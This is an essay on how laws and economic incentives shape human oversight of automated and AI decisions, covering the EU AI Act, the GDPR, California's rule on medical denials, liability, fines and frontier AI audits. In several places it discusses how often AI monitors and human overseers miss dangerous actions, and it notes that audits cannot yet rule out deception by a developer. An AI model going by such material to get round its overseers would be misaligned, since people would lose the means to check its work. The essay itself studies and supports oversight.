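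Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse every dangerous command but blocked only 13.6% of them. A regulator might not consider such oversight effective, but the technical standards that could settle the question are late.

The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The amount of reviewing depends on the number of matches rather than the number of faces scanned. If cameras at a stadium scan 50,000 visitors and wrongly match one in a thousand, there are 50 false matches. Two people who each spend a minute on every false match would spend a combined 100 minutes.

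The word "separately" matters because a second person catches fewer errors if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of the 50 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only two of the matches. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the second person can see the first one's answer, both will confirm about six. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

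Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. It also confirms a grace period for systems already on the market. If a developer first sells a credit-scoring system to banks in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. For AI in some products, the Commission can limit Article 14's requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection.

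### Data protection law: a person for those who object

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies and covers ordinary software as well as AI. It could therefore cover a scheme like Robodebt, whose hand-written rules might not count as AI under the AI Act.

Under the article, software may not make a decision about a person entirely on its own if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for that person. Refusing a loan would usually qualify, but removing a single listing probably would not. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

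In these cases the human work grows with the number of objections, as it does under the Digital Services Act's complaint rule. If a bank's software refuses 300,000 applications a year and 2% of those applicants object, reviewing the objections at half an hour each takes 3,000 hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. Reviewing every refusal at the same rate would be 75 full-time jobs.

Adding a person can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if that person has real influence over it. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out a "token gesture." In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender would not avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who always follows the score. Adding a second AI would not help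 either, because a decision made by two programs is still solely automated.

The duty to involve a person before a decision can weaken when there are too many cases for the available people to review. The same guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist, because people can't practically read them all.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would normalize automated decisions in areas such as jobs and public services.

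Governments seemed reluctant to accept the changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to have one in February. The current Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

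### California: a clinician for every medical denial

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so it applies to simple list-matching programs like Cigna's PxDx. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs denials in batches without opening a file would not meet this standard, although the law sets no minimum time per case.

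The rule is much cheaper than it sounds because software can still approve care. US insurers deny about 850 million claims a year, according to The Week. Among the marketplace plans KFF studied, only 5% of the reasons for denial concerned medical necessity. If that share held everywhere, clinicians would need to review about 42.5 million denials a year. At ten minutes each, this would take about 3,500 full-time clinicians nationwide. California's law binds only the plans the state regulates, so it would require far fewer.

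The rule may also lead insurers to approve more small claims automatically, because a real review before a denial can cost more than the claim. Patients would benefit, but insurers would also pay more claims they shouldn't, and those errors rarely draw complaints.

The three laws give different weight to each kind of check:

| Check | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | California, medical denials |
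|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every decision | Sufficient if the reviewer understands the system and can overrule it; a biometric match needs two people | Takes the decision outside the article if the review is real | Required for denials, and the reviewer must be a clinician |
| Random sample | Useful for monitoring, but someone must also be able to step in | Not sufficient | Not sufficient, though insurers must periodically review how the tool performs |
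| Complaints and appeals | Not sufficient | A required safeguard where a contract or consent allows automation | Too late, because a clinician must make the original denial |
| AI checker | Can support the overseer | Not sufficient | Can approve care but not deny it |
| Sending some cases to people | Can be sufficient if people also watch the rest | Covers only the cases people decide | Sufficient if every possible denial goes to a clinician |
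| Gate | Can enforce limits and stop the system | Not sufficient | Can block a denial that no clinician has signed |
| Proofs and records | Can help people monitor the system | Can help explain a decision, but don't replace a person | Can show that a clinician signed, but not that the clinician thought about the case |

### Why a company might skip a useful check

Most of the decisions in these examples fall outside all three laws, so companies choose how much checking to pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes this choice in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls slowly because people have limited time and must learn from experience.

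The measurability gap is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the part of the agents' work that people can afford to verify. Suppose agents can do 50 of a company's 100 kinds of task this year, and its staff can afford to verify 40 of those. The gap is 10 kinds of task, and the verifiable share is 80%. If next year agents can do 80 and staff can verify 44, the gap is 36 and the verifiable share is 55%, even though people are verifying more than before. (Counting tasks simplifies the paper's model, which uses cost curves.)

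Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone." Companies have a reason to automate this work anyway, because they keep the gains and other people bear part of the risk. With invented figures, suppose that each completed task earns a company $10, that the AI costs $0.10 per task, and that one task in 100 goes wrong and causes $2,000 of harm. The average harm is $20 a task, but the company bears only a tenth of it, or $2. A $5 check would catch every error:

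| | Company's gain per task | Everyone's gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $7.90 | −$10.10 |
| With the check | $4.90 | $4.90 |

The check is worth four times its cost, but the company earns $3 more per task by skipping it. Competition adds to the pressure to skip it, because a rival that doesn't check can charge less.

The paper also predicts a shortage of people who can verify AI decisions, based on a model rather than measured effects. Experts learn through routine work, so a company that automates junior jobs would train fewer future experts. Senior staff may also record what they know as training data, which would help AI replace them.

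### Does verification still depend on human time?

For some work, people are no longer the bottleneck, contrary to the model's key assumption. A computer checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 in only minutes. Amazon's solvers answer about a billion questions a day. In these cases the cost of checking has fallen along with the cost of doing the work, so the measurability gap can shrink as AI improves.

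People still have to spend time on the specification, but once they agree on one, they can reuse it for any number of decisions. Catalini and colleagues' assumption fits better where nobody can write a specification, such as when deciding whether a customer deserves a refund.

Their paper warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. The research on correlated errors supports this. But a checker with blind spots can still do better than the people available, as Anthropic's did in the experiment with dangerous commands.

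A cheap AI checker can also give the company a reason to check its AI's work even if no law requires it. If the checker costs $0.05 per task and catches 80% of the errors in the example above, it prevents an average of $16 of harm per task. The company bears a tenth of that harm, so it saves $1.60 per task by spending $0.05, ignoring the cost of false alarms. The remaining errors would still cause an average of $4 of harm per task. The case for legal intervention is strongest for harms that cheap checkers miss and companies don't pay for.

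### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would give them a reason to check. A company gains from a check if

share of the harm it bears × harm the check prevents > cost of the check

In the example, the $5 check prevents $20 of harm, so a company liable for more than a quarter of that harm will pay for the check. Lawmakers don't have to prescribe a particular check, and a company that bears the full cost of the harm has a reason to find the cheapest one that works. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, a $5 review would prevent $2.72 of harm, and it wouldn't be worthwhile even for a company liable for all the harm. The company would have to find a better check or stop automating the task.

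However, victims have to notice the harm and prove who caused it, and many small losses never reach a court. A small company may also be unable to pay for a disaster. And liability does little to change a company's behavior if the company doesn't know about its weakness. Knight already had a strong financial reason to install the limits it lacked, because the money at risk was its own.

Insurance can help with the last two problems. An insurer has the money to pay victims, and before it sells a policy it can inspect the company's checks and charge less if they are good. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell AI work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, an arrangement the researchers call "liability-as-a-service."

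But full insurance coverage could make a company careless again, so the company should still bear part of each loss. AI errors may also be hard to insure because, while car accidents mostly happen independently, one faulty model can cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer needs enough capital to pay them all at once.

### Fines large enough to make rare audits work

A regulator can't examine every company all the time, so a company that breaks the rules may never get caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis of this problem in 1968. A company that cares only about money will comply if

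p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose an insurer saves $2.4 million a year by having doctors sign denials they haven't read, and the regulator audits one insurer in 20 each year. If an audit always uncovered the practice, the fine would have to exceed $48 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. The auditor doesn't need to read every file, because even if only 1% of the reviews are fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Relying on that sample lowers the chance of being caught in a given year from 5% to 4.75% and raises the necessary fine to about $51 million.

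If the insurer's volume doubles, the auditor can still sample 300 cases, but the insurer saves $4.8 million and the fine needed to deter it doubles too. A fixed maximum fine therefore deters less as companies automate more. For breaches of its high-risk rules, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which deters only gains below €15 million a year if the chance of getting caught is 5%.

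More frequent audits may work better than very large fines. Auditing 300 files at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which costs $15,000 at $100 an hour. If the regulator audited every insurer each year, a fine of about $2.5 million would be enough to outweigh the $2.4 million saving. Smaller fines are also easier to collect and less likely to bankrupt a company over a mistake.

The auditor has to recognize a fake review, which is hard if the only evidence is a signature. Insurers would need to record how long each doctor spent on a case and which documents the doctor opened, and protect those records against later changes. Planting errors in some of the cases would test the reviews more directly. The formula also assumes the company knows it is breaking the rule. Knight's managers believed they were complying, so a larger fine might not have changed their minds.

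### Audits of AI developers

An audit of one insurer doesn't show whether the AI model behind its decisions is sound, and many companies may use the same model. Much of the evidence on AI checkers comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make them. An independent auditor could test a checker on cases its developer had never seen to find out whether the published miss rate holds.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. Auditors would see confidential information about the models, security and internal decisions, and would compare the company's practices with its own claims, the law and industry standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

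| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a review of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
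| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For now, then, even a good audit can't exclude the possibility that a developer deceived the auditor in some important way.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under such a rule, the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode would have expired when the company changed the model behind the checker. Automatic monitoring would cover fast-changing parts between deeper reviews.

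Auditors have a reason to be lenient when they are paid by the companies they audit. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It also asks governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to buy AI only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers those risks. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, and those organizations would get more work if governments adopted these ideas.

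### Naming a responsible person

Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that after a wrongful decision, someone must explain what happened, accept responsibility and offer a way to correct it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this claim. Accountability also has a practical benefit, because a manager who will have to answer for a system has a reason to ask about its miss rate and act on warnings. The US market-access rule creates this incentive by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls. In 2014, government lawyers raised doubts about the income averaging used in Robodebt, and an official who had to certify that the scheme was lawful would have found those doubts harder to ignore.

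The objection is that the named person may only absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

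The same could happen to people who sign off on decisions. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken about ten years of full-time work, so no doctor could have taken real responsibility for them all. The people who designed the process could have changed it. An organization that names a responsible person should choose someone who can change the rules, hire more reviewers and stop the system. It should also give reviewers who sign individual cases enough time to examine each one and refuse to sign.
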